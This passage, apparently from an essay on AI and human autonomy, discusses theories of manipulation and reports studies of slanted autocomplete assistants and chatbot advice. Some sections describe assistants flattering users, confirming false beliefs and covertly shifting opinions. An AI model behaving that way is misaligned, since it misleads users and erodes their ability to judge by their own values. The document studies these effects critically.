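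Christman addressed this in his 1991 paper "Autonomy and Personal History" by adding a condition about how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of anything that would prevent it, such as a drug. The hypnotised man's desire fails this test if he would have walked out on seeing what the hypnotist was about to do. If a woman loves gardening because her grandmother taught her, her desire to garden is her own as long as she would have been content to see it develop. The condition therefore allows for deep influence, including influence that began in childhood.

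The condition gives questionable results in two cases that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. In one, a person freely gives up her autonomy. For example, a recruit might join a sect knowing that its training will make him obey its leader without question. Because he accepted the process, the condition counts his later obedience as his own, even though he has stopped making decisions. In the other, a person endorses a desire but not the means by which someone forced it on her. A violinist whose father locked her in her room to practise may hate what he did and still love the violin. Because she would have resisted the process, the condition implies that her love of the violin isn't hers, which seems wrong.

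Under Christman's later test of alienation, the question is whether the violinist could fit the desire into an acceptable story of her own life. This test handles her case better because she can reject her father's methods without rejecting the music. It helps less with the recruit, and the hypnotist remains at least a partial problem for both versions. A thorough enough hypnotist could also change the standards by which the man judges the process, so that he would watch a recording of the session and approve of it. The test works only if those standards are independent of the influence he is judging.

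### Whether a manipulated person can be autonomous

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that a manipulated person always loses autonomy. They illustrate this with Breakthrough, an imaginary app that helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped their choices, and prompts them to reconsider their motives in light of what its algorithm rates as good reasons. Cordula, an avid user, drops several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, trains for a triathlon, and is content with these changes.

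Cordula evaluates her motives, revises them and responds to reasons, so she counts as autonomous on the two accounts that Klenk and Hancock consider. Yet they think that the app has an overpowering influence on her and that she seems manipulated. They also argue, more generally, that manipulation could have entered at any step in how a person came to endorse something. We can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it, and so on. If one manipulated step removed her autonomy, hardly anybody would be autonomous.

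The best reply to the example is that it never establishes manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. The example is persuasive only while it is unclear whether the app does more than send reminders. Breakthrough's reminders are open and encourage Cordula to reflect. If the app does nothing else, she may depend on it too much, but nobody has manipulated her. If its algorithm also steers her in ways she couldn't easily discover, she is being manipulated, but then she no longer knows all her reasons for dropping her friends and may not be fully autonomous in that decision.

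Klenk and Hancock also present their opponents' definition of manipulation as stronger than it is. They say that Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence that makes people fail to slow down and reflect. In the original, the words about slowing down describe what nutrition labels encourage and are not part of the definition.

The general argument is harder to answer, because a person's history is full of influences she never noticed, and a theory of autonomy has to tolerate most of them. But the argument shows only that past manipulation need not destroy a person's autonomy as a whole. A single manipulated decision can still be less her own than it would otherwise have been, just as Ali lacked autonomy over her work assignments but not over her life. The fitness company wrongs Marta by exploiting her Sunday evenings even if she deletes the offer unread, but whether she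 has lost any autonomy is a separate question. Klenk and Hancock conclude that claims about such losses require empirical evidence, and they seem to be right.

### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments with software that suggests how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue that social media was good (508 participants) or bad (491). A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the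 tab key.

People who wrote with a model whose suggestions favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media was good, and a model with negative suggestions had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of this, since a difference remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the task. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

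The writers' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said that social media was good for society, against 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues put the effect at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable model and 0.19 for the hostile one, both small by the usual conventions. Few writers said that the model's suggestions were unbalanced, 10% when the suggestions matched their own view and 30% when they opposed it. Between a fifth and a third thought the model had affected their argument.

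The researchers in this experiment asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the writing task, by which point the task had affected their answers. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, addressed this problem and also tested warnings. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which involved 2,582 people, in detail.

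In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some had no help, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. On a scale from one to five, the opinions of those who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group's. The suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did. According to Dolan, the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

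For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with or without slanted suggestions from GPT-4. The opinions of those who saw suggestions shifted towards the positions the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not shift. Again, most people failed to notice. About three-quarters of those who saw the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

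The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). Warnings may work better when a system argues openly, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found it easier to resist a chatbot they believed to be biased.

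Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing, so neither shows whether the change lasts. Both used strongly slanted suggestions from models that are now several generations old. The results show that this kind of influence is possible, but not how much of it occurs in ordinary use.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and showed each of them a replay of their session. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so that part of their evidence is not independent of that experiment.

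Many of the writers had begun asking whether they agreed with the model's suggestion instead of what they themselves thought, and their standard for agreeing was low. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another participant said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to him without the suggestions. Even people who rejected a suggestion often argued against it, so their essays still covered the model's topic. In the reanalysed sessions, writers who had an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone, and their essays leaned towards the topics it had suggested.

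Yet they felt in control because they could always delete or rewrite the text. They could choose among the ideas they saw, but could not control which ideas appeared.

### Applying the tests to the results

Rational persuasion explains some of the shift. The suggestions contained arguments, and a writer who had never considered misinformation now had a reason to worry about it. But people who read the arguments as a list changed their opinions less than people who saw them while typing, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Perhaps the typists thought harder about each argument, which would still be rational persuasion. Williams-Ceci mentioned other explanations to Dolan that rely less on reasoning. People may infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing, adjust their opinions to match it, or find the suggested points easier to remember.

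On the hidden-influence account, the writers who received no warning were manipulated. The researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose, most writers didn't notice, and the interface probably exploited a general tendency to accept what is already on the screen. The warned writers are a harder case because they knew about the slant and their views shifted just as much, which counts against the idea that people can simply allow for an influence they know about. But Susser and colleagues say that notice alone doesn't neutralise manipulation, and that the target must also understand who is behind the influence, how it works and why. A warned writer knew that the suggestions were biased, but probably not that they would affect her even if she rejected them all. On this account, the influence can therefore still count as hidden, but only if "hidden" includes influences that people know about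 and don't fully understand.

The same account does not count an unintended slant as manipulation, because there is no manipulator. A model's answers may favour one side because of its training data, without its developer knowing. The effect on Marta would be the same as if the slant were deliberate.

Testing for present endorsement gives the opposite result. Almost all the writers endorsed what they had written, and one told Bhat and colleagues that he had drifted from his neutral position but "was fine with it". If endorsement were sufficient, the experiments would give no cause for concern. But nearly everyone passes this test because the suggestions themselves produced the agreement.

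The historical condition is met if the writers would not have resisted the change in their opinions had they attended to the process. The man who was fine with his drift had just watched a replay of it, which is close to what Christman requires. But the interviewers revealed the assistant's slant only after the interview, so he didn't know the most important fact about the process. In the 2026 study, people did learn about the slant and kept their new opinions. They may have accepted how they came by those opinions, not believed the warning applied to them, or been unable to undo the change. To test the condition properly, researchers would have to show each person the slant and the size of her own shift, then ask whether she wanted to keep the new opinion.

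Klenk and Hancock could say that most of the writers were autonomous even if the researchers had manipulated them. About a quarter of the writers in the 2023 experiment accepted no suggestions, and several interviewees rejected text that didn't match their experience, so they were still responding to reasons. But one interviewee said the suggestions had led her to think less about the advantages of social media. Someone in her position can respond well to every reason she considers even though the software changes which reasons she considers.

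| Test | Writer with no warning | Writer with a warning | Slant that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation | Manipulation only if "hidden" includes how the influence works | No manipulation |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Probably no manipulation, since nobody is aiming at her opinion |
| Present endorsement (Frankfurt) | Opinion is her own | Opinion is her own | Opinion is her own |
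| Historical condition (Christman) | Not her own if she would have resisted on learning of the slant | Her own only if she understood the process and accepted it | Not her own if she would have resisted on learning of the slant |

The last column matters most to a developer. A company that never meant to slant its assistant passes tests of manipulation, because those tests apply to the company's conduct. Its intentions are irrelevant to the historical condition, which applies to the user's opinion. Someone assessing an assistant needs both, because tests of manipulation identify who has done wrong, while the historical condition can reveal a loss of autonomy even when nobody has. The historical condition is the better guide to whether Marta's opinion is her own, but it is much harder to apply because it depends on what she would have done in circumstances that never arose.

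### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned part of this debate into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5 and rolled back nothing that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The European Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 explain how it interprets the prohibitions but are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

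The guidelines treat the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) as cumulative, so a system that escapes one of them escapes the prohibition:

1. **Conduct.** Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the companies that deploy a system as well as those that build it.
2. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 covered only subliminal ones.
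3. **Distortion.** The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. **Decision.** The distortion causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. **Harm.** This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

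The second condition resembles the hidden-influence account but is broader. Recital 29, which explains the purpose of the prohibition, includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The condition might therefore cover the warned writers, whereas a strict reading of Susser and colleagues might not. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects the person's autonomy. They also interpret "purposefully" to cover some systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. An accidental slant is different, because a model can favour one side without having learned any technique for getting people to agree.

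The third condition doesn't require intent either, only an effect. The fourth requires a comparison with what the person would otherwise have decided. A control group provides that comparison, but it shows only that a system changed the average, not that Marta in particular would have decided differently. A regulator might need to show that to prove harm to her.

If a company sells an assistant that deliberately slants its suggestions about the congestion charge, the technique may well be manipulative. But if Marta only comes to like the charge half a point less, she has changed an opinion without making a decision. If she then votes differently, she has made a decision, but the significant harm is hard to identify. Recital 29 mainly concerns serious effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests, and voting for the wrong reasons is not such an effect.

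Small effects on many people are also hard to fit under the provision. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. The provision mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that a distorted election harms the electorate, but it is unclear from the wording whether that kind of harm counts.

The harm condition also excludes manipulation that leaves people no worse off. An app that secretly steers its users towards exercise would probably be lawful under Article 5(1)(a), but on Susser and colleagues' account it would still damage the users' autonomy. The article doesn't mention open threats either, so these would have to meet the definition of a manipulative technique or fall under other laws. These limits make sense for a prohibition that carries heavy fines, since few people want regulators to police every slanted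 sentence. But a developer can comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still sell Marta an assistant that leads her to hold opinions she would disown if she knew where they came from.

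## Personal autonomy: using AI to decide how to live

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, as Marta does when she asks the assistant whether to leave her job at the housing association. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of chatbot users do so regularly. Such a conversation can damage Marta's personal autonomy even if nobody is manipulating her. The assistant may show her too few options, flatter the view she already holds or make the decision for her, and over time she may find it hard to decide anything without it.

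### Narrowed options and adapted preferences

In Elster's example, a fox stops wanting grapes because he can't reach them. Elster thinks a preference formed this way isn't autonomous. The philosopher Donald Bruckner disagrees, and people do often adapt to their circumstances without any obvious loss of self-government. A runner whose knee gives out may take up swimming and come to love it. If she can say what she gave up and why, and is still glad of the change, her love of swimming seems to be her own.

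Recommendation systems make that kind of review difficult. The runner and the fox both know what they are missing, but someone who sees only what a platform selects may not. Prunkl gives the example of an American from an ethnic minority whose platforms keep offering her songs, videos and products that reflect the culture of the white majority. Each recommendation looks harmless, but over the years she may change her tastes, or her picture of herself, to match what she sees.

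On Christman's account, her new tastes are her own only if she could reflect on them without distortion. Prunkl argues that the recommendations distort this reflection, since most users can neither change the pattern nor see what it leaves out. This objection applies only to filters that users can't inspect or adjust, since nobody could search millions of songs without a filter.

A chat assistant can narrow a choice more subtly, through the considerations it raises and the attention it gives to each. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether this happens even when the assistant is told to stay neutral. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for someone facing a real dilemma and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, three groups discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.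 The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending an action, and the instructions named no values. A control group read a fixed set of considerations drawn from the same models.

Right after the conversations, all three groups gave more weight than the control group to values that serve a person's own interests, relative to values that concern other people. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations but had almost disappeared by the third round, which involved no AI.

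A brief change of emphasis is not an adapted preference, and the participants were advising other people, not deciding for themselves. But a brief change can still matter if a person acts during it. Suppose Marta has until tonight to answer an offer of a better-paid job elsewhere, and her partner wants to stay in their city. If she talks it over with the assistant and accepts straight away, returning to her usual priorities tomorrow won't help her much.

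### Flattery, scripts and dependence in real conversations

Experiments can't tell us how often ordinary conversations go wrong. To find out, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

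- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgements are inauthentic to her values;
- her actions are misaligned with her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe, falsely, that the forest is only degraded scrubland. Or it might push her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above nature. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values, but run short of time and submit a public comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express her position. The false belief is a failure of competence, because she lacks adequate information. The ranking is a failure of authenticity, because it isn't her own. In the third case her beliefs and values are intact, but her action doesn't reflect them.

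A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls his access to medicine and much of what he understands about his own health, so she could easily disempower him, but a good doctor doesn't.

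Flattering confirmation was the most common way conversations risked distorting users' beliefs. Users brought a suspicion or a hope, Claude endorsed it in emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED", and they built further beliefs on the endorsement. Claude rarely made things up outright. The beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, which Claude could know only from the user's account. For example, a user who wrongly suspects that her manager wants her gone may resign if Claude agrees with her.

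Other assistants flatter people too. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour. Marta asked for advice because she wasn't sure, and an assistant that always agrees with her makes her more confident without telling her anything new. Its flattery is easy to mistake for respect because it never seems to impose anything on her.

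Users who delegated decisions to Claude mostly had it write scripts for them. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users often seemed to send the messages unchanged. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. A theorist of authenticity would say something similar about them. Relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers. The researchers also found users who left moral verdicts to Claude, which mainly concerns moral autonomy.

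The researchers in this study treat dependence as one of four "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely, rather than as a form of disempowerment. The others are emotional attachment, vulnerability and treating the assistant as an authority. In severe cases of dependence, people consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Rates of potential and actual disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each factor. This correlation doesn't show that the factors cause disempowerment, since people in a crisis may both rely on an assistant and make decisions they regret.

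*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had information about the user from a survey, and a third had neither. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed, though each day's change was small.

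After the five days, people who had used the version with a memory, or the version with no personal information, felt less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the survey information showed no such drop in comfort with friends and experts. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the drop was caused by the chatbot or by five days of thinking about difficult relationships.

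*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal argument for taking even small changes of this kind seriously. It argues that a system that can only talk gains influence over events as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. Even if a developer finds before release that no single answer can do much harm, the amount of harm an answer can do will therefore change with use. Whether it changes much over months or years is unknown, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there has been little long-term research on how chatbots affect autonomy.

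### How common the damage is

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every kind of disempowerment potential and every amplifying factor. It also checked for signs of actual damage, such as regret or action based on a false belief, where the potential was moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from the ratings and from summaries of similar conversations instead of reading the transcripts.

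| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, share of all conversations | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but many people use AI assistants. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 also showed signs of severe vulnerability.

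The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because a case counted only if the user revealed the damage in the same conversation. Marta might regret her resignation for years without mentioning it to the assistant. Most users who adopted false beliefs also kept believing them, so they had nothing to report.

The figures for severe potential could be too high or too low. To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

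The rarity of severe ratings makes the problem worse. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in a hundred, its mistakes could account for nearly the whole figure, and 50 conversations are too few to rule out that error rate. On the other hand, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations in which the full ratings would have found moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as precise, and it seems best to take them as a rough indication of scale.

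Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks an assistant how to live.

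The researchers also examined how the rates changed between late 2024 and late 2025, using more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase, since the rates rose within those subjects too.

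The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the data can't show that newer models disempower people more. The rise was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, for example, fewer people will give a thumbs down to a broken program, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind, and to those in which they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They rated conversations in which they had acted against their own values much worse than average, probably because many already regretted what they had done. Ratings seem to reflect this kind of damage only once the user has noticed it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots that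 adapt to their users. A robot that anticipates what someone wants and saves her effort will do well on measures of engagement, even if she gradually stops making decisions.

This matters because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which steers training by predicting which answers people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had the model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. Such training might not make the problem much worse, but developers can't rely on it to correct the problem. The researchers also accept that many people may simply want to defer, which would be a more innocent explanation for the high ratings.

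All these results come from one company's assistant, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow people over time or learn what they would have done without Claude. They can say that some conversations had the potential to disempower people and that a few people seem to have suffered for it, but they can't say how much of that Claude caused.

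### Which lost skills matter

People who rely on an assistant may lose the skills it replaces, which is known as deskilling. Sharma and colleagues count such a loss as disempowerment only when a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered in this sense, because they can still go where they want using satellite navigation.

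*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between *replacement*, a broadly neutral substitution of mental work, and *displacement*, which is harmful. It also cites an experiment in which drivers who followed audiovisual guidance did worse on tests of orientation and route recognition than drivers who used paper maps. The guided drivers had still chosen their destination, even though they learned less about the route.

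In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) worry more about lost skills, because they define autonomy partly by what a person can do. They focus on *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill, such as medicine. A doctor could lose autonomy over her diagnoses but keep it everywhere else. They argue that AI advice can erode both her competence and her values within that domain.

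The doctor's competence may suffer immediately, because she often can't tell when the system is failing. People can see when a shovel is broken, and a radiologist can pause a scan when she sees that the patient has breathed. Most AI systems give no such warning, so the doctor doesn't know when to stop relying on the system and think for herself.

Over a longer period, she may also lose the ability to do without it. Buijsman and colleagues gather evidence from several professions:

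- Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided.
- Doctors who had relied on AI systems became less confident in their own diagnoses.
- Auditors who had worked mainly with audit software performed audit tasks less well than colleagues with similar experience.
- Students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, but when researchers removed it, their comments became shorter and more generic.

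Buijsman and colleagues' main medical evidence for the erosion of values is an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute. Participants classified medical images with help from a biased AI system, and they continued to make more errors after the system was gone. Buijsman and colleagues also cite the 2023 experiment with opinionated writing assistants, in which few people noticed the slant. They fear that many small changes of this kind could leave a professional with values she never had the chance to accept or reject. They consider this worse than losing a skill, which she can practise again, because once her values have changed she may see nothing to repair.

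The evidence on competence is fairly persuasive, although some of it is self-reported and the student study wasn't designed to detect long-term effects. The evidence on values is much weaker. Misclassifying an image is a factual mistake rather than a change in what someone cares about, and Vicente and Matute tested people on only one unaided task. Rahman and colleagues measured values directly and found that the change soon faded. Months of daily advice might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments don't show it.

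The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Buijsman and colleagues also accept that some losses of skill are harmless. A programmer who has become worse at writing code alone may not have lost anything important if she writes it better with AI. The hard case is a doctor who can no longer diagnose unaided but whose AI system is almost always right. Buijsman and colleagues would say that she has lost autonomy in her work. For Sharma and colleagues, it depends on whether she still understands her patients' conditions accurately and treats them as she thinks right, which she may do as long as the system works.

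The two accounts mostly agree about decisions over a person's own life. To decide whether to leave her job, Marta has to notice what makes her unhappy, imagine the alternatives and work out what she would regret. If she lost those abilities, she would be worse at judging by her own values, so both accounts would count this as a loss. An assistant that tells her what she really wants could take over most of this work, while one that updates her CV takes over none of it.

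Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people would lose autonomy even to an AI that acted in their best interests. Once the AI decides better than they do, deciding for themselves will seem irrational, and they will lose the ability through disuse. Krook compares the result to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't make good ones.

This argument is about the future and has little data behind it. It also assumes that we can rank outcomes without asking who chose them. If Marta cares about finding her own way to a career, a better-paid job that an AI picked for her isn't simply a better outcome. Krook's comparison to conservatorship is also limited, because Marta can close the app, whereas a person under conservatorship can't dismiss the guardian. The comparison becomes more apt if years of relying on the app leave her unable to manage without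 it.

### Deferring as an autonomous choice

A person can take someone else's advice and still govern herself. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, list consenting to another's guidance among the things a person can do autonomously, though they also ask whether growing deference to algorithms will weaken people's capacity for self-determination. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't disempowering in itself. Marta may let the assistant plan her meals because she would rather think about something else. An assistant that made her justify every choice would impose an ideal of self-reliance that she may not share.

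Deferring is most clearly autonomous when a person has decided to do it, would notice if it were going badly and could stop. Marta's meal plan easily passes this test, because she will know within days whether she likes the food. Following advice to leave her job is riskier, because she may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and she may not be able to get the job back.

AI can also widen people's options. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, both overall and for warmth and effectiveness. Such advice may greatly help people who have no friends to ask or can't afford a professional. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes research on using AI as a cheap alternative to a financial adviser. The AI mentioned liquidity, or how easily people could get at their money, in 83% of its answers, although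 only 6% of users had brought it up.

That is useful to anyone who hadn't thought of it. But the AI also consistently pointed people towards safer options, such as savings accounts and government bonds, although only a fifth of them had asked about saving. The same advice can give a person more to consider and also tilt her towards one choice.

The evidence on career advice is also mixed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) discusses a randomised trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect. Those who used it scored slightly higher on career flexibility and, a month later, had explored a wider range of careers. The agent may have opened up possibilities for them, but the trial measured outcomes and not what happened in the conversations, so it is unclear whether the agent also took away some of their autonomy.

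The largest of these trials shows how readily people follow AI advice. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

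These are self-reports, and the high rate in the control group suggests that many people will say they followed almost any friendly suggestion. More troubling, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the risk. They may be right, but a person can check serious advice carefully and still follow it, and very little of the advice in this trial was harmful. To distinguish careful agreement from blind trust, researchers would have to give people some bad advice and see whether they rejected it, which would be hard to do ethically when the stakes were high.

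The trial also gives Marta little reason to expect that handing over a decision will make her happier. Talking about a personal problem made people feel slightly worse at first than talking about hobbies did, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ in well-being. People who had followed advice about their problem felt better than those who hadn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. However, the trial tested only one conversation, and good career advice may take years to help.

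## Moral autonomy: asking AI what is right

Marta's question about her friend, who claims for overtime he hasn't worked, differs from her question about her career because getting it wrong would harm other people. Suppose the assistant correctly tells her that she ought to report him, and she does so only because it told her to. The tenants, whose rents cover the overtime, are better off. Many philosophers would still say that something has gone wrong, though they disagree about what it is and how much it matters.

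### What a person gives up by deferring

Philosophers discuss this problem under the heading of moral testimony. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim offered without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". It seems odd for Marta to take someone's word for what is right, even if the speaker is reliable and she could gain knowledge that way, though few people would object to her taking a colleague's word for the overtime rules.

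Scepticism about morality doesn't explain the oddity. If nobody had moral knowledge, Marta should stop making moral judgements, but the usual view is that she should make her own. The difficulty of finding a reliable moral judge doesn't explain it either, because Marta has the same reason to doubt her own judgement.

Hills's explanation is that testimony can pass on the knowledge that an act is right, but usually not an understanding of why. She treats moral understanding as a set of abilities, which include following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion from the reasons, in this case and in similar ones. If Marta has only the verdict, she may not know what to do next month, when a badly paid cleaner adds an hour to his timesheet for travel that the association ought to cover.

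Hills also thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change just because someone told him to, he does the right thing, perhaps with good motives, but not for those reasons. Julia Markovits replies that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word acts for a good reason, and that someone who follows moral advice can do the same.

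Some critics doubt that moral understanding is separate from knowledge. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A clerk who was once unfairly reported by a colleague may grasp something about Marta's choice that she would not get from any explanation.

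Hills accepts that deferring is sometimes the best a person can do. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, he should believe them. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad.

David Enoch goes further and defends deference even for competent adults. He describes a friend whose judgement about whether wars are justified has proved better than his own, and concludes that he should adopt the friend's view when they disagree. A person who acts on a mistaken moral view may wrong others, so she should reduce that risk if she can. If Marta insisted on working out the answer herself, knowing that someone else was more likely to get it right, she would be risking her friend's livelihood and the tenants'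 money for the sake of her own moral development.

Enoch seems right about urgent decisions that could harm other people, and Hills can concede most of this. Marta can defer tonight and still gain the understanding Hills cares about by working out the reasons tomorrow. But Enoch's argument applies only if Marta knows that the assistant is a better judge than she is, which is much harder to establish for a chatbot than for an old friend.

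### Whether an AI adviser could have authority

Joseph Raz's test for legitimate authority describes what Marta would need to establish. Roughly, a person may treat someone's directives as binding if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following them than by weighing those reasons herself. A hiker who obeys a mountain guide's order to turn back is more likely to get home, which she already wanted to do. She follows the order in place of weighing the risks herself, rather than treating it as one more consideration.

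Raz later added that, on the question at hand, getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. He also held that people must be able to find out who has authority over them. The test applies separately to each person and subject, so an adviser could pass it for Peter but not for Marta.

People already rate AI highly as a moral adviser. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

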